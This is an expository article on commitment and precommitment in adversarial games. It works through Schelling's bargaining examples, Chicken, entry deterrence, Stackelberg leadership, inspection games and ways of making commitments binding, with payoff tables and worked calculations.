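# Commitment and Precommitment in Adversarial Games

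## Threats that nobody believes, and what it means to commit

In game theory, a commitment is a step that a player takes in advance to remove one of their own later options or make it less attractive. A general who burns the bridges behind his troops commits them to fight. A politician who makes a public promise is committed less firmly, because breaking it would be embarrassing but still possible. Giving up freedom in this way brings no direct benefit. Any gain comes from an opponent who sees that the player cannot back down, or would suffer for doing so, and so gives way. Writers call the same step a precommitment to stress its timing, and that is the usual word when people restrict their own later choices, as dieters do.

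*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) is the classic treatment of commitment as a bargaining tactic. Its examples include wage talks, tariff negotiations, and two trucks loaded with dynamite that meet on a road wide enough for one. In each case, both sides would prefer any of a range of agreements to none, but they want different ones, and each tries to guess how far the other will go before backing down. People in that position make threats, many of which would hurt the person who carried them out, and the other side usually knows it.

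In game theory, a game is any situation in which each player's result depends on what the others do. A payoff is a number that represents how good an outcome is for a player, all things considered. Two small games show why some threats fail and what a commitment changes.

### Chicken

Two drivers head towards each other on a narrow road, and each must decide at the same moment whether to swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, the driver who went straight gets 1 and the one who swerved gets −1. If neither swerves, they crash and each gets −10. The first number in each cell is the first driver's payoff.

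| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **First driver swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **First driver goes straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. If both drivers swerve, they are not in equilibrium, because either could go straight and get 1 instead of 0. Nor are they if both go straight and crash, because either could swerve and lose 1 instead of 10. That leaves the two cells in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves. Both are equilibria, because the driver who went straight would drop from 1 to 0 by swerving, and the driver who swerved would drop from −1 to −10 by going straight. Theorists call these equilibria pure because neither driver chooses at random.

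There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each driver chooses at random and goes straight with probability *p*. A driver who swerves loses 1 whenever the other goes straight, which averages −*p*. A driver who goes straight gets 1 with probability 1 − *p* and −10 with probability *p*, which averages 1 − 11*p*. Drivers will choose at random only if both options have the same expected payoff, so −*p* = 1 − 11*p*, and *p* = 0.1. Each driver then expects −0.1, and one meeting in a hundred ends in a crash. Both would do better if they agreed to swerve, but neither would have a reason to keep the agreement.

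The drivers can't work out from the payoffs which of these equilibria they are in. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), the background essay to the economics prize the two men shared, analyses a Chicken game between countries that want the same territory, where each can mobilise its army or hold back. A tiny asymmetry in the payoffs may lead both to expect that the country with more to gain will mobilise and the other will hold back. Without such a cue, the mixed equilibrium seems more plausible, and it carries a real chance of war.

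The size of that chance depends on the stakes. If the winner gains *w*, the lone swerver loses *l* and a crash costs each driver *c*, the same calculation as before gives *p* = *w* / (*w* + *c* − *l*). A bigger prize makes the drivers bolder, and a worse crash makes them more careful. Less obviously, making the loser's humiliation milder also makes them more careful, because swerving becomes a better option. According to the prize essay, the lesson for war is that, for plausible numbers, improving the loser's outcome matters as much as limiting what the winner takes.

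Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, uses a close relative of Chicken to explain property. Two people can each claim or leave a valuable thing. In Myerson's teaching notes, a lone claimant gains 9, and the two lose 1 each if they both claim and fight. In the mixed equilibrium, each claims nine times out of ten, they fight in 81% of meetings, and the losses from fighting cancel the gains on average. In either pure equilibrium, one person claims the thing and the other leaves it. Myerson suggests that ownership amounts to everybody expecting the same person to claim. Custom, an arbitrator or a coin toss can establish that expectation, and Schelling called such a cue a focal point.

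One player can also settle the matter by making a commitment. If the first driver can no longer swerve, and the second driver knows it, the upper row of the table no longer applies, and the second driver chooses between payoffs of −1 and −10.

All of this assumes that the crash is the worst outcome for both drivers. The prize essay notes that a country may find the humiliation of backing down worse than war. If the lone swerver's payoff is −11 instead of −1, going straight is the better choice whatever the other driver does. Both drivers then go straight and crash, and a commitment to go straight no longer influences either of them.

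### A price war that nobody expects

In Chicken the players move at the same time. Most threats are about what one player will do after another has moved, so a game that models them needs an order of moves. Suppose a company has a market to itself and a rival is thinking of entering. If the rival stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent earns 10. If the rival enters, the incumbent can share the market, which gives each of them 4, or start a price war, which leaves the rival with −2 and the incumbent with 1. The incumbent wants to keep the rival out, so it announces that it will start a price war if the rival enters.

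The rival can judge whether to believe the threat by reasoning backwards from the last decision. Once the rival has entered, the incumbent gets 4 if it shares the market and 1 if it carries out the threat, so it shares. The rival can work this out beforehand and will enter despite the announcement, because entering gives it 4 and staying out gives it 0.

Yet the announcement is part of a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the rival stays out and the incumbent plans to fight any entry. The rival wouldn't gain by entering, since it would get −2. The incumbent wouldn't gain by changing its plan, since it collects 10 whatever it plans if the rival stays out. The equilibrium doesn't require that the incumbent be willing to go through with a price war, because the rival never enters.

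The textbook chapter *Extensive Games with Perfect Information* attributes the difficulty to how theorists write a game down. A table leaves out the sequence of moves and represents each player as having chosen a complete plan that cannot be revised. Anyone who analyses the entry game as a table therefore assumes that the incumbent can commit, which is what is in doubt.

In 1965 the German economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter test. A Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect if its strategies also form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, which is roughly any part of the game that begins at some decision and runs to the end. This means that players would still want to carry out each planned response if the situation arose. In the entry game, the part after entry is a subgame, and there the incumbent does better by sharing the market than by fighting. Only the equilibrium with entry and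 a shared market is therefore subgame perfect.

The verdict does depend on the rival being sure of the incumbent's payoffs and good sense. If the rival thinks there is a probability *q* that the incumbent will fight anyway, out of anger or by mistake, entering is worth 4 − 6*q* on average, and the rival stays out once *q* passes two thirds. So a threat can be credible, in the sense that the other side has good reason to expect its execution, well short of certainty. (An incumbent that expects a whole string of rivals also has more reason to fight the first one.)

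Now suppose that, before the rival decides, the incumbent signs a contract to pay a penalty if it ever shares the market.

| Outcome | Entrant | Incumbent, no penalty | Incumbent, penalty of 2 | Incumbent, penalty of 3.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rival stays out | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Rival enters, market shared | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Rival enters, price war | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With a penalty of 2, the incumbent would still rather share, so the rival enters and the incumbent loses 2 and gains nothing. With a penalty above 3, the incumbent prefers the price war to sharing. The rival sees this and stays out, and the incumbent earns 10 without ever paying the penalty. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) finds the same kind of threshold in his own examples and likewise concludes that penalties below it are simply a loss, so a sensible player doesn't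 take them on.

The entry game also shows that a threat can fail even if carrying it out would hurt the target more than the person making it. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa's 1957 textbook, *Games and Decisions*, used the phrase "This will hurt you more than it hurts me" to describe what makes a threat plausible. The incumbent's threat meets that standard but still fails, since a price war lowers the entrant's payoff by 6 and the incumbent's by only 3 compared with sharing. Schelling rejected the standard for roughly this reason. His example is a man who threatens to blow his brains out over your new suit unless you hand him the last slice of toast. Whether you hand it over depends on whether you know he has arranged matters so that he must do it, not on which of you would suffer more. Schelling did think the comparison matters somewhat when threats may fail by mistake, since a player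 who stands to lose more from carrying out a threat will then be slower to make it.

### Binding oneself to constrain somebody else

The incumbent raised its payoff from 4 to 10 by making one of its own outcomes worse. Schelling states this as a paradox in the 1956 essay: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself." He therefore thought the phrase "bargaining strength" misleading. Money, intelligence and skill in debate are often useful, but a skilled negotiator may find it hard to look as obstinate as a man who really is obstinate. Someone who knocks at a door and says he will stab himself on the porch unless he gets $10 is more likely to get it if his eyes are bloodshot. A government that can't collect its taxes may receive aid that donors would refuse if it could.

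Schelling borrowed a doctrine from accident law to explain how a commitment affects the other side. The two parties to a collision may lose the ability to prevent it at different times, so the law asks who had the "last clear chance" to avoid it. In bargaining, a player who commits leaves that last chance to the other side. If one driver speeds up until he cannot stop in time, the second driver has to yield once he realises this. A legislature that attaches a rider to a bill at the very end of its session leaves the president to choose between the bill as it stands and no bill. The economist Arthur Smithies, a colleague of Schelling's, used the term "coercive deficiency" for the tactic of spending an annual budget so early in the year that nobody can decently refuse more money.

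In all of these cases the other party still decides, and could decide badly, so the committed player does not win outright. Schelling stresses in the later book that the outcome depends on a second player whom the first cannot directly control, and that the commitment works only through that player's expectations. He therefore insists that the other side must fully appreciate its position. A driver who cannot stop gains nothing, and may die, if the other driver hasn't noticed.

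He also counted many kinds of manoeuvre as commitment. Some remove the option of backing down, as with the speeding driver. Others pass the decision to somebody who will want to carry out the threat. An insurance company with a reputation to protect, for example, will sue where a private citizen would settle. Still others penalise the player for backing down, as in the incumbent's case or when a house buyer makes an enforceable bet that he won't exceed his offer. A person who wants to escape an invitation can arrange a prior engagement or, failing that, deliberately catch cold.

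### Resolve, bluff, threat, promise and warning

Several everyday words sit close to commitment, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Resolve is a firm intention with nothing outside the mind to enforce it. An incumbent that is merely resolved to fight still faces 4 against 1 when the rival arrives. A public declaration is harder to classify. If a buyer says privately, "I will not pay more than sixteen," that is resolve. But suppose he says it loudly in front of people whose good opinion he needs, and they are bound to hear of it if he pays more. If paying seventeen would then mean an intolerable loss of prestige, and the seller understands all this, Schelling thinks the declaration alone may be a commitment. The buyer needn't feel any more determined than before, because the declaration has made retreat worse for him.

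A bluff is a false claim about the facts or about what the speaker has bound himself to do. A buyer who lies about his income to get a lower price is bluffing. But suppose a buyer would pay twenty and the seller knows it. The buyer says he is firmly resolved to stop at sixteen, and the seller gives in. The buyer may have meant it because he was convinced that the seller would yield, and he may not know himself what he would have done otherwise. Schelling concludes that "bluffing" doesn't describe this case adequately, which seems right, since the buyer had no fact to misreport. Still, the buyer had not committed himself, because nothing would have stopped him from paying seventeen.

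A threat announces a response that the speaker would not otherwise want to make. Schelling distinguishes it from an ordinary commitment, which fixes a course of action, because a threat fixes a reaction to what the other side does. The driver who can't swerve has made an ordinary commitment, while a country that will mobilise if, and only if, its neighbour does has fixed a reaction. Such a threat can deter even if the response is not certain. With Chicken's payoffs, an aggressor who gets 1 if nobody responds and −10 in a war loses on average once the chance of a response exceeds one in eleven. The distinction between commitment and threat is less clear when a country stations a small force on disputed ground from which the troops could not escape. Sending them is an unconditional act, but it serves as an unspoken threat because it makes full resistance to an attack far more likely.

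In Schelling's usage, a warning only reports what the speaker would do anyway. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is a warning, and telling him that you will shoot him is a threat. *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling's chapter on military threats, gives two cases from the Second World War. When Churchill said that the British would fight on the beaches, nobody imagined that he had spent the night before recalculating whether it was good policy. Going to war over the German attack on Poland was a different kind of decision, and an earlier threat to do so would have needed something to back it. The distinction is hard to apply because a successful commitment turns a threat into a warning. Before the incumbent signs its contract, "enter and I will cut prices" is a threat. Afterwards the same sentence accurately describes the incumbent's incentives, which the rival only has to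 be brought to believe.

A promise, like a threat, announces a response that the speaker would not otherwise want to make, but one that the other side welcomes. A threat fails if the person threatened can release the threatener from it, so the threatener has to be bound to somebody else, or by circumstances. The recipient of a promise, however, holds the power to enforce it or release the speaker from it. Schelling points out that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. It is a privilege because nobody would lend to a company that could not be sued. People who lack any such device can be in serious trouble. A kidnapper may want to free his prisoner, and the prisoner may gladly swear to keep quiet, but they may find no way to make the oath binding.

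A game in *The Strategy of Conflict* shows that threats and promises can be hard to distinguish. Column moves first and chooses I or II, then Row chooses i or ii. In each pair of payoffs below, Row's comes first.

| | Column chooses I | Column chooses II |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Row answers i** | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| **Row answers ii** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 |

Without a threat or promise, Row would answer I with i and II with ii, so Column picks I and gets 5. To push Column towards II, Row threatens to answer I with ii, which would cut Column's payoff to 1. Even if Column believes the threat, it fails by itself because Row would still answer II with ii, leaving Column with 0. Row must also promise to answer II with i. Column then expects 1 from I and 4 from II, so Column picks II and both players get 4. The promise benefits Column once II has been chosen, but its whole effect is to make the threat work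 and leave Column with 4 instead of 5. Schelling eventually treated threat and promise as names for different aspects of one tactic. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, makes the general point that people who expect punishment whatever they do have no reason to behave better.

### What Schelling did to game theory

The tools for stating all this precisely mostly came later. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that theorists could reduce any game with successive moves to a single table of complete plans. He then simplified further, to a list of what each coalition of players could guarantee itself. Most game theorists of the 1950s worked with such lists, and few made much use of Nash's equilibrium, though he published it in 1951. Myerson argues that Schelling's examples broke this habit. Whether a threat works depends on who moves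 first and who knows what, and those details disappear from a list of coalitions and tend to get lost in a table too. Schelling produced many cases that the existing theory couldn't handle, but he offered no general mathematical theory to replace it.

Some of Myerson's evidence comes from asides in other people's papers. In a 1961 footnote, John Harsanyi, until then a theorist of rational bargaining, responded to Schelling's criticism by promising to extend his theory to games without binding agreements. In 1964 Selten remarked that the prevailing approach had assumed away the problems of commitment that Schelling raised, and his work on subgame perfection followed a year later. Harsanyi's models of players who don't know each other's preferences date from 1967–68. Myerson wrote his review for a conference in Schelling's honour, so he was probably somewhat generous, but the citations are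 quite specific, and the prize essay also credits Schelling with inspiring Selten.

*Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short recollection by Schelling from 1993, says that the idea of commitment came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's founding book on games, not the book itself. He then repeatedly saw it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations in Europe and Washington. *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, a historian's account by Fontaine (2024), traces Schelling's 1956 essay to bargaining over aid between the United States and its allies, not to the nuclear strategy for which many people know him. It dates his military turn to the summer of 1957, which he spent at RAND, an American research institute that worked on defence. Fontaine cautions that while allies take it for granted that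 they will negotiate, an enemy may not want an agreement at all, and then a commitment may have no concession to win.

Schelling said his house buyer's bet would work because it changed the buyer's true incentive "voluntarily, conspicuously, and irreversibly". The incumbent's contract would have to do the same, but it might be reversible. Once the rival has entered, the incumbent would gladly pay whoever is owed the penalty a smaller sum to waive it. The rival might also never hear of the contract, in which case it would enter as before. Finally, a penalty for sharing the market deters nobody unless someone is able and willing to collect it, whereas a driver who can't stop needs no further motive to keep going.

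## When binding yourself pays and when it costs

The value of a commitment is what a player gets with it minus what the same player would get without it. By that measure, the incumbent's contract was worth 6. If both players would otherwise move simultaneously, the value is what a player gets as the leader, who commits while a follower watches and responds, minus what the same player would get in simultaneous play. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes this value of commitment as what acting first is worth, and it can be negative.

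The standard example comes from the economist Heinrich von Stackelberg, who analysed competing firms in 1934. Suppose two firms make the same product, and each earns 12 minus their combined output on every unit it sells. If they choose quantities at the same time, each produces 4 and earns 16 (the Cournot outcome). If one firm commits to a quantity *q* first, the other's best response is (12 − *q*)/2. The leader then does best by producing 6, and the follower responds with 3. The leader earns 18, which is 2 more than without commitment, and the follower earns 9, which is 7 less. These profits fit the general formula in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025), where the leader's profit is always twice the follower's.

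The leader has to be unable to change its choice. Once the follower has settled on 3, the leader would rather cut its output to 4.5 and earn 20.25. A follower who expected that would produce more than 3, and the leader's advantage would shrink.

### Committing to an action or to a mixture

*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses a smaller game to show how much a leader can gain. The leader picks the row, and her payoff is listed first.

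| | Follower picks Left | Follower picks Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Leader picks Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader picks Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Up gives the leader 1 more than Down in either column. When both players move at the same time, the follower therefore expects Up and picks Left, and both get 1. But if the leader can commit to Down, the follower does better with Right, and the leader gets 2. She gains 1 by committing to an action that is worse for her whatever the follower does, only because he switches to Right. Announcing Down without committing to it would not be enough, as with the incumbent's price war.

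She can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy, or mixture, which means choosing at random with fixed probabilities. She then needs to play Down only often enough to keep the follower on Right. If she commits to Up with probability 0.49 and Down with probability 0.51, the follower averages 0.49 from Left and 0.51 from Right, so he still picks Right. The leader gets 3 nearly half the time and 2 otherwise, an average of 2.49. By moving the probabilities closer to one half, she can get as near as she likes to 2.5, a gain of nearly 1.5 over simultaneous play. The follower ends up with about 0.5, half of what he gets in simultaneous play.

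This depends on the follower seeing the probabilities but not the draw. If he saw the draw, he would answer every Up with Left, and randomising could never bring her more than the 2 she gets from Down. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2024) says a mixture makes sense in practice when followers can learn how often the leader takes each action over the long run but can't see what she has done this time. Even then, a follower with few observations may misjudge the probabilities, and *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) gives examples in which such errors turn the leader's advantage into a loss.

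Inspections fit the description well. In an example from *Lecture Note 16* (Kroer, 2022), an inspector decides whether to inspect and a second player, here a firm, decides whether to cheat. Cheating hurts the inspector whether or not she catches it, so she mainly wants to deter it.

| | Firm cheats | Firm complies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Inspector inspects** | −6, −9 | −1, 0 |
| **Inspector stays away** | −10, 1 | 0, 0 |

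In the only Nash equilibrium, the inspector inspects one time in ten, the firm cheats one time in five, and the inspector's average payoff is −2. The firm is indifferent between cheating and complying when the inspection frequency is exactly one in ten, and it strictly prefers to comply when the frequency is slightly higher. If the inspector can commit to that slightly higher frequency, she loses only the cost of the inspections, about 0.1 on average, so commitment is worth roughly 1.9 to her. If she could commit only to always or never inspecting, she would do best to always inspect, for a payoff of −1.

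What I find odd at first sight about such games need not stay odd for long.

The inspector inspects about equally often with and without the commitment, and only the firm's behaviour changes. In simultaneous play the firm can't comply all the time, because an inspector who expected full compliance wouldn't inspect, and then the firm would gain by cheating. An inspector who has committed keeps inspecting even when she expects to find nothing.

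Security planners first applied this kind of model at Los Angeles International Airport. According to Kroer, it assumes that the attacker observes the defender's probabilities perfectly, that the defender knows the attacker's payoffs, and that the attacker is perfectly rational. The first assumption may matter less than it seems, because Conitzer reports that in a broad class of these games the defender's best commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so it remains a reasonable choice even if the attacker isn't watching.

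### What a leader can count on

In some games, a visible commitment can hurt the player who makes it. In matching pennies, two players each lay down a coin. The first wins 1 from the second if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. In simultaneous play, both choose at random with equal odds and expect 0. If the first player openly commits to heads, the second lays down tails, and the first loses 1. If the first player instead commits to choosing at random with equal odds, the expected payoff is 0, the same as in simultaneous play.

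The same holds in every two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that a player who reveals her best mixture in advance can expect exactly the value of the game, which is also her equilibrium payoff in simultaneous play. Committing to that mixture therefore neither helps nor hurts her. A leader gains from commitment when the follower's best response also suits her, and in a zero-sum game their interests are directly opposed.

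Outside zero-sum games, leaders who can commit to mixed strategies have a more useful guarantee. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that leadership is advantageous in two-player games when the leader may commit to any mixture and the follower always chooses a best reply to it. Kroer gives a short proof for the case where an indifferent follower breaks ties in the leader's favour. If the leader commits to her part of the Nash equilibrium that is best for her, the follower's part is still a best reply. He will therefore play either that part or another best reply that she likes at least as much.

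Usually the leader doesn't need this goodwill, since she can shift her probabilities slightly to make the reply she wants strictly better for him, as in Conitzer's game. But if two of the follower's actions always give him the same payoff, no shift will make him prefer one to the other. The leader's possible payoffs then form a range. Von Stengel and Zamir show that the bottom of this range is at least as high as her worst Nash payoff and the top at least as high as her best. A leader whose follower doesn't break ties in her favour could therefore get less than she would in her best Nash equilibrium. They also warn that most of their conclusions no longer hold with three or more players.

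*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that, except in games with special ties, if the leader's best commitment is a single action, then that action and the follower's reply form a Nash equilibrium. So when she can earn more by committing than in any equilibrium, her best commitment is a mixture. In Conitzer's game, for example, committing to Down earns her more than the equilibrium does, and committing to the mixture earns her more still.

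### Ruling out only some actions

Real commitments are often less exact than these. A firm that builds a large factory makes high output more likely but doesn't fix how much it will produce. *The Limits of Limited Commitment* (Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, 2024) models this with a leader who first publicly chooses a set of actions from a list of such sets. She and the follower then move simultaneously, and she must pick an action from her chosen set.

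In their duopoly, a firm that produces *x* while its rival produces *y* earns *x* − *xy* − 0.6*x*². Without commitment, each firm produces 5/11 and earns about 0.124. A leader that can commit to an exact quantity produces 1, the follower produces nothing, and the leader earns 0.40. If the leader can commit only to producing less than 1.5 or to producing at least 1.5, it chooses the higher range and produces 1.5, which again keeps the follower out. The leader would prefer to produce less, but it still earns 0.15, more than the 0.124 it earns without commitment.

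A different list leaves the leader worse off than no commitment. Its first option is a middle range, from just above 1/8 up to 1/3, and its second is everything outside that range. If the leader takes the first option, it produces 1/3 and earns about 0.081. The second option includes the ordinary quantity of 5/11, but the leader can earn even less by choosing it. If the follower responds to that choice by expecting an output of only 1/8, the follower produces about 0.73. The leader would then like to produce about 0.23, which it has ruled out. Among the quantities still open to it, 1/8 earns slightly more than anything above 1/3, so the follower's expectation is correct and the leader earns about 0.024. A leader that foresees this takes the middle range and earns about a third less than it would without any commitment.

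This is one of two equilibria. In the other, the follower expects 5/11 after the second option and the leader earns the usual 0.124. The harm also arises only if the leader has to commit. If it could keep all its options open, it could secure at least its lowest payoff from simultaneous play. Bizzotto and colleagues prove that the same minimum holds whenever the list divides the possible actions into ranges without gaps or overlaps.

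Overlapping ranges can also hurt the leader. In a second example, two firms choose where to build on a line from 0 to 1 and want to be near each other. The leader can commit to staying at or below some point, say 3/4, or to staying at or above 1/4. If it rules out the top quarter, the follower may still expect it to go as far as 3/4 and respond by building at 1. The leader would like to move closer but can't. Its payoff is about 0.34, compared with 0.5 under simultaneous play.

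### The price of a discarded steering wheel

So far the follower has always responded sensibly to what he sees, but in Chicken the leader may have reason to doubt that he will. Suppose the first driver throws his steering wheel out of the window, and the second driver then yields with probability *r*. The first driver gets 1 if the other yields and −10 if they crash, so his average payoff is 11*r* − 10. He averages −0.1 in the mixed equilibrium, so discarding the wheel is better only if *r* exceeds 0.9.

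The threshold comes from the mixed equilibrium, in which the second driver already swerves nine times out of ten. Throwing away the wheel helps the first driver only if it makes the second more likely to swerve than that. If the second driver has thrown away his own wheel, he can't swerve, so *r* is zero.

Chicken has several equilibria, so the value of the commitment also depends on what the driver expected without it.

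| What the first driver expects if he keeps the wheel | His payoff | Discarding it is better if *r* exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| He alone will swerve | −1 | 0.82 |
| Both will play the mixed equilibrium | −0.1 | 0.90 |
| Both will swerve | 0 | 0.91 |
| The other driver alone will swerve | 1 | Never better |

A drastic step helps a driver most when they would otherwise certainly lose the contest, and a driver who expects to win doesn't need one.

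These figures leave out bluffing. A driver who keeps the wheel may be able to drive straight for as long as he dares and swerve at the last moment if the other doesn't. If the other driver yields to this bluff with probability *s*, the bluffer's average payoff is 2*s* − 1. Discarding the wheel is better only if *r* exceeds (9 + 2*s*)/11. This threshold is 0.82 if the bluff never works and 0.91 if it works half the time. Whenever the other driver fails to yield, being unable to swerve lowers the committed driver's payoff by 9, because he crashes instead of being embarrassed.

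Flexibility also has value because circumstances change. *Decision Flexibility* (2013) treats the value of being able to revise a decision as the difference in expected value between revising it after new information arrives and sticking to the original commitment. In the entry game, suppose the incumbent signs the contract with a penalty of 3.5, and then, with probability *z*, the government introduces a subsidy that makes the rival willing to enter even if it faces a price war. Without the subsidy, the rival stays out and the incumbent earns 10. With it, the rival enters and the incumbent fights a price war and earns 1, when it could have earned 4 by sharing the market if it hadn't signed. Signing therefore earns the incumbent 10 − 9*z* on average, which is more than the 4 it would earn without a contract as long as *z* is below two thirds.

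An incumbent would do better if it could wait for news of the subsidy and sign only if none appeared. It would then earn 10 − 6*z* on average. If *z*, the chance of a subsidy, is one in five, waiting is worth 8.8 and signing at once is worth 8.2. But the rival may enter while the incumbent waits, and if the incumbent loses its chance to sign, it is back to earning 4. With these numbers, it should sign at once if it thinks there is more than about a one-in-eight chance of being too late.

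## Making a commitment hard to undo

The incumbent in the entry game could buy its way out of its contract. Once the rival has entered, the incumbent would earn 1 from a price war, and the person owed the penalty would get nothing. If the incumbent pays that person 1 to cancel the contract, it can share the market and keep 3, so both gain. A rival who expects this will enter. Economists call it renegotiation when a committed player undoes the commitment by agreement with whoever was supposed to enforce it.

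A player can make backing down harder by removing the option, by attaching a penalty to it, or by handing the decision to another person or a machine. Penalties owed to someone else are especially easy to bargain away.

### Removing the option

An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, even if it is later tempted to. *National Security Strategy* (Slantchev, 2014) applies this idea to a crisis between two countries, modeled as a game of Chicken. Like a driver who throws away the steering wheel, a country that destroys its means of backing down gains if the other country sees this and gives way. Its payoff is then 1, compared with an average of −0.2 in the mixed equilibrium.

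Two commanders famous for getting rid of their ships were binding their own soldiers at least as much as they were trying to impress an enemy. Agathocles, the ruler of Syracuse, burned his fleet after landing in North Africa in 310 BC to attack Carthage. According to the ancient historian Diodorus, he wanted his men to see victory as their only hope of safety, and he also couldn't spare the troops to guard the ships. He had not bound himself, though, and about three years later, when the campaign had gone badly, he slipped away by sea and left his army behind. Hernán Cortés ran his ships aground in Mexico in 1519 (he is often said to have burned them) after some of his men had plotted to seize one and sail to Cuba.

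Everyday versions are more reliable. Schelling mentions bank vaults with time locks, trucks with signs saying that the driver doesn't control the alarm, and a rule at Yale that stopped instructors from changing a grade once it was recorded. Police officers carried numbered traffic tickets they couldn't erase. An officer who wrote down the licence number before speaking to the driver could no longer let him off, so the driver had nothing to gain by threatening the officer.

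The same reasoning applies to an opponent, who is more likely to retreat if a way out exists. Slantchev points out that people often get this wrong. In the *Iliad*, the Trojans badly want the Greeks to go home, yet they repeatedly try to burn the Greek ships.

An experimenter can remove an option more cleanly than a general can. In an ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide some money, and a responder accepts or rejects. Chlaß and Miettinen (2025), in *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, had pairs divide 12 euros in whole euros. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder first named a minimum share. The proposer saw this figure, and the responder could not later accept less. A proposer who cares only about money will settle for 2, so the responder should demand 10.

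Responders with a perfect commitment device asked for about half, or slightly more, rather than everything they could take. Their commitments were less aggressive than proposers' offers in the ordinary ultimatum game, although the two roles carry the same incentives. The power to commit still helped responders, since proposers took the larger share in the ordinary game. Of the explanations they considered, Chlaß and Miettinen favour reciprocity and a concern that both players should have equal opportunities.

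### A bet on the price of a house

Schelling's house buyer uses a penalty. The house is worth $20,000 to him, and the seller knows it. Suppose the seller would rather sell for $16,000 than keep the house. Any price between the two is then better for both than no sale. If the buyer merely says he won't go above $16,000, he has no good reply when the seller holds out for more.

The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for the house. He forfeits $5,000 if he pays more, but nothing if he pays $16,000 or walks away. The table shows what he gains from buying at various prices and includes a smaller forfeit for comparison.

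| Price | No bet | Forfeit of $3,000 | Forfeit of $5,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $16,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| $16,001 | $3,999 | $999 | −$1,001 |
| $17,000 | $3,000 | $0 | −$2,000 |
| $18,000 | $2,000 | −$1,000 | −$3,000 |
| $20,000 | $0 | −$3,000 | −$5,000 |

With the $5,000 forfeit, the buyer loses at least $1,001 at every whole-dollar price above $16,000, so he would do better to walk away. He can now tell the truth about his limit, and the seller can check it by reading the bet. The seller's best remaining choice is to sell for $16,000, unless he is angry enough to keep the house.

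The forfeit has to be at least $4,000, which is what the buyer gains at the price he wants. With a forfeit of $3,000, the seller can hold out for a price just short of $17,000. The buyer would then spend almost $20,000 in all, including the forfeit, and would be hardly better off than if he had paid the full price without a bet.

The buyer could also have made his claim true by changing what the house is worth to him. If he likes it because it is close to his business, he could move the business far enough away that the house is worth only $16,000 to him. But then he gains nothing by buying at $16,000. The bet is more useful because it lowers the most he will pay without making the house less valuable to him.

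### Buying off the third party

The seller can offer the third party, say, $100 to cancel the bet. As long as the bet stands, the buyer will never pay more than $16,000, so the seller will sell at that price and the third party will never collect the $5,000. The third party therefore does better to take the $100. The seller can then go back to the buyer and try for any price up to $20,000.

Schelling explains the weakness by distinguishing a transfer cost from a real cost, which uses up something, such as time or fuel, that nobody can hand back. The forfeit is a transfer cost. If the buyer pays it, $5,000 goes to the third party, and the buyer, seller and third party together are no poorer. There is therefore always a deal among them that allows the sale at a higher price, and if all three can negotiate together, the range of possible prices is as wide as before the bet. By betting, the buyer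 moves part of the negotiation to the third party, hoping that he will be harder to reach or have less reason to concede.

A buyer can therefore strengthen the bet by making the release expensive. If the third party lives far away, the seller has to pay for the journey. Schelling also suggests betting with many people. Suppose the buyer makes fifty bets of $100 each, and the seller has to spend $100 to find each person and persuade them to release the buyer. Getting all fifty releases costs the seller $5,000 and raises the price he can get by at most $4,000. Getting only some of them doesn't help either. The first ten cost him $1,000 and leave a forfeit of $4,000, which still holds the price at $16,000. Each further release costs him $100 and raises the possible price by $100, so he never recovers the first $1,000.

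Another solution is to use a third party who refuses to renegotiate. In a footnote about firms that sell royalty rights for the same purpose, Schelling imagines institutions that buy such claims and whose success depends on a reputation for never renegotiating.

Experimental subjects who can choose their own penalty for backing down often set it too low. Chlaß and Miettinen describe a 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders announced both the smallest offer they would accept and the penalty they would pay for accepting less. Suppose a responder demands 6 and sets the penalty at 4. If she is offered 5, she gets 1 after the penalty by accepting and nothing by rejecting, so she will accept, and the proposer can see this. Proposers conceded more when the penalty was high enough to make the demand credible, but responders commonly chose weaker, partial commitments.

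### Handing over the decision

Union leaders can bind themselves by giving up control of their own members. Suppose they want a wage of $2 and expect management to offer $1.60. Before the talks, they persuade the members that the company can afford $2, and perhaps even that any negotiator who doesn't get close to it must be incompetent. Leaders who then settled for $1.60 might lose their positions, or find that the members refused to go along. Management now faces a strike that the leaders can't prevent, because their own campaign took away their power to do so. Schelling calls this only a plausible purpose of such campaigns. An observer can seldom tell whether the leaders planned the effect, sensed it or produced it by accident.

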